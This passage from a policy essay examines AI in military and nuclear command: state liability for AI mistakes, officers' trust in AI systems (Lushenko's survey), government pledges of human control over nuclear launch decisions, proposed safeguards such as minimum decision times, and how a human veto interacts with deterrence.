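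It is awkward to call a mistake "honest" when nobody held the mistaken belief. A court can ask what a captain thought he saw on his radar, but a program may leave no comparable account. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence, Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) similarly argues that opaque algorithms can make it impossible to establish a state's intention or knowledge, and takes this as support for judging states by the effects of their actions.

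Holding a state responsible for its AI's mistakes regardless of how careful it had been would be simpler, and it would stop the state from avoiding responsibility by blaming its software. The reasonable-mistake test could leave 300 sailors dead and no state in breach of the law, but it gives governments a stronger reason to document their tests. International law could combine the two by excusing a careful state from the charge of aggression but still making it pay for the damage. Neither rule holds any leader personally to account, since taxpayers normally provide the compensation.

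### Forgiving people and forgiving machines

A country that has just lost two warships will decide how to respond long before a court rules. Deeks warns governments that adversaries may forgive human errors more readily than machine errors, and gives this as a reason not to deploy systems that are no more accurate than people.

She offers no experiment to support the warning, but there are good reasons to take it seriously. Mistakes made out of fear are familiar, and a government can show regret by dismissing the officer responsible. A software fault may also be present in every copy of the program. If each drone had a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly attacking a ship it met, and the fleet met 200 ships in the next month, the chance of another wrongful attack would be about 18%. The victim would have a reason to destroy the fleet unless the owner quickly withdrew it.

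Two real cases suggest that forgiveness probably depends at least as much on the number of deaths and the conduct of the responsible government as on whether a person or a machine made the error. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan, killing nobody, and blamed a technical malfunction. Pakistan protested and demanded a joint investigation, but it did not retaliate. India later found that officers had broken procedure and dismissed three of them. The *Vincennes* killed 290 people through what the United States described as a human mistake, and Iran did not accept the explanation. Washington later gave the ship's captain a medal for his service, and in 1996 it paid $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting liability.

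### What American officers trust

Human control is effective only if the people in control trust a machine when it deserves trust and refuse its advice when it doesn't. Lushenko's October 2023 survey of war college officers gives some idea of what senior officers look for in a machine. Many of the respondents had served for decades, and the United States draws its generals and admirals from such officers.

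Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the US Army uses in a large war against an equal opponent. The descriptions randomly varied nine features:

- whether the technology operated on land, in the air or in space
- its purpose
- its precision
- how autonomous it was
- how many civilians it killed
- how many soldiers it saved
- how much it helped the mission
- who regulated it
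- which other countries used it

The officers rated their trust from 1 to 5, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, on which 0.5 is neutral.

| Feature of the technology | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Shared control between human and machine | 0.68 |
| Full autonomy | 0.59 |
| Highest precision | 0.70 |
| Lowest precision | 0.59 |
| International regulation | 0.67 |
| American regulation | 0.66 |
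| Most civilian deaths | 0.47 |

*Selected results from Lushenko's survey. Each average covers all the descriptions with that feature.*

The officers preferred shared control, but even fully autonomous systems received average ratings above neutral. Civilian deaths affected their trust far more than autonomy did. They trusted regulated systems more than unregulated ones, with no significant difference between international and American regulation. Learning that China or Russia used the same technology made no clear difference, which counts against the idea that fear of falling behind makes officers trust AI.

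The survey in Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* is small. Lushenko reports nearly 100 usable responses, which produced more than 800 ratings, and says the convenience sample doesn't represent the American military. The officers also weren't dealing with a crisis when they answered. The scenario concerned a technology in a war that had already begun, though Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions. Officers' trust in a drone that finds tanks may not extend to a program that recommends starting a war.

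One respondent wanted accuracy above 95% from a strike system with no human to hold accountable. A nuclear warning system that was wrong on 5% of days would raise about 18 false alarms a year. Officers who moved from battlefield systems to nuclear ones would need very different expectations of accuracy.

Lushenko gave the same survey to nearly 500 American officer cadets in November 2023. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept inaccurate systems, particularly when those systems helped the mission most. The West Point cadets whom Kahn and colleagues tested were fairly good at resisting wrong advice. But they were a different group doing a different task, and people may also say they trust a machine and still check its answers.

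### What governments have promised

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the best-known promise of human control when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. The United States, Britain and France had made a broader promise in 2022, in a joint paper for a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea joined neither.

| Commitment | Main wording | Legal force | What it leaves open |
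|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China, 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Political statement | All warning and advice before the decision |
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Political statement | Which actions are critical, and how much involvement is enough |
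| American defence act for 2025 | AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions | Statement of policy in a law, with no penalty attached | The advice on which the president decides |
| UN General Assembly resolution, December 2025 | Calls for human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that use AI | Recommendation | How anyone would check |

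*Official commitments on human control of nuclear weapons.*

The president with six minutes and one assessment would fully satisfy the American–Chinese statement, because a human would make the decision. The 2022 promise is stronger because it also covers actions critical to informing the decision, which surely include producing an assessment that may start a nuclear war. But a government could claim that an officer who glanced at the screen and passed the figure on was "involved".

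Political promises are also easy to change. The United States repeated the 2022 wording in a draft declaration on military AI in February 2023, but left it out of the version that other states endorsed that November. An American policy framework of October 2024 prohibited agencies from using AI to remove humans from actions critical to informing the president's nuclear decisions, but a president can replace it without congressional approval. Congress did not pass a 2023 bill that would have banned federal spending on any launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control.

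The United States and Russia voted against the 2025 UN resolution, which suggests that nuclear powers prefer commitments they have worded themselves. Given its other commitments, the American vote does not show that the United States wants machines to launch missiles. A more general UN resolution, from December 2024, affirmed that international law applies to military AI at every stage of its life cycle. This supports Deeks's approach to mistakes but does not settle which legal test is right.

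These promises do not cover warning and advice, which matters because AI is already used for both. Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by its director, Daryl Kimball, quotes the commander of American nuclear forces as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to his command's mission. He was referring to analysing large amounts of data, so his remark does not show that AI filters launch warnings. Kimball worries that faster processing could weaken human oversight of nuclear plans as well as of the final decision. A president who picks from a list of prepared attacks has limited control if nobody had time to examine how a program drew up the list.

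### Making control operational

Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that a broad political principle is not enough, and that cooperative security agreements must turn it into operational safeguards. The five conditions of effective control suggest what these might be:

- A minimum time between the warning and any decision to launch.
- A second source of warning that does not use AI, shown to the leader separately.
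- Regular drills in which some of the machine's confident assessments are false.
- A written rule that any officer in the chain may stop and question an assessment.
- Legal protection for officers who do so, even if they turn out to be wrong.

Renic offers a way to set the minimum time. In his brief for Erskine's collection, he proposes testing for "suffocation points", where people can no longer exercise meaningful control, and using virtual reality to run the same decision at different speeds. A government might find, for example, that its leaders reject 80% of false warnings when they have twenty minutes, 50% when they have ten and 15% when they have six. It would then know that a six-minute procedure gives them little real control. Renic would count the inclination to think ethically as part of control, so the drills should also record whether anyone asked if launching was right.

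Rivals would find most of these safeguards hard to verify. They could invite each other's officers to watch a drill, but the host could use a different procedure in a real crisis. Legal protection for dissent and a second source of warning are worth having even if the rival cheats, because they reduce a government's own risk of error. A minimum decision time is harder to adopt alone, at least for a state that expects to lose its missiles in a first strike.

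### The conflict with deterrence

Human control is effective only if the human might refuse. This conflicts with the commitment argument, which depends on a threat that nobody can withdraw. The seriousness of the conflict depends on what the threat is for.

An effective human veto weakens deterrence only slightly when the purpose is retaliation. In the earlier example, an enemy that would gain 10 from victory and lose 1,000 in a nuclear war should hold back if the chance of retaliation is above about 1%. Even an officer who would refuse to retaliate nine times out of ten leaves a 10% chance, about ten times what deterrence needs. A state with secure forces can therefore keep an effective veto and lose almost no deterrence. A small nuclear power whose forces might not survive an attack would lose more, because the possibility of refusal would further reduce an already low chance of retaliation.

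The conflict is much worse when a state uses the threat to take something. If the leader has a working veto and the target expects the leader to use it, the target has little reason to yield.

A government might try to avoid this problem by letting an officer stop a launch if he judged the warning false, but not if he merely thought the war was wrong. Suppose the machine would certainly fire if the target defied the threat, and would fire by mistake 1.5% of the time if the target yielded. If the officer stopped 90% of the mistaken launches and wrongly stopped 20% of the others, the chance of war would be 80% after defiance and 0.15% after yielding. The target should still yield, and the risk of a mistaken war would be a tenth of what it was without the officer.

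In theory, this keeps most of the threat and prevents most accidents. But an officer who did not want to kill millions of people could report that the warning was false, and the target might count on him to do so. The officer would also be responsible only for judging whether aircraft had crossed a line. Nobody at that moment could decide whether crossing it justified a nuclear war, so responsibility for that decision would rest entirely on the leader who had set up the threat.

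Nominal human control can combine the disadvantages of human and automated launch decisions. An adversary who sees that a human must approve the launch may gamble on a refusal, while that human has neither the time nor the information to catch a false alarm. A government may end up in this position if it wants its threats to seem automatic but also wants to present its decisions as made by humans.

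The official promises of human control can also make it harder to coerce others with automated threats. If a state has publicly promised human control and later announces that its missiles will launch automatically, other governments can conclude either that it has broken its promise or that it is bluffing. A state that wants nuclear weapons only for retaliation and has secure forces therefore loses little by making the promise, while a state that hopes to gain from automated threats has more reason to avoid it.
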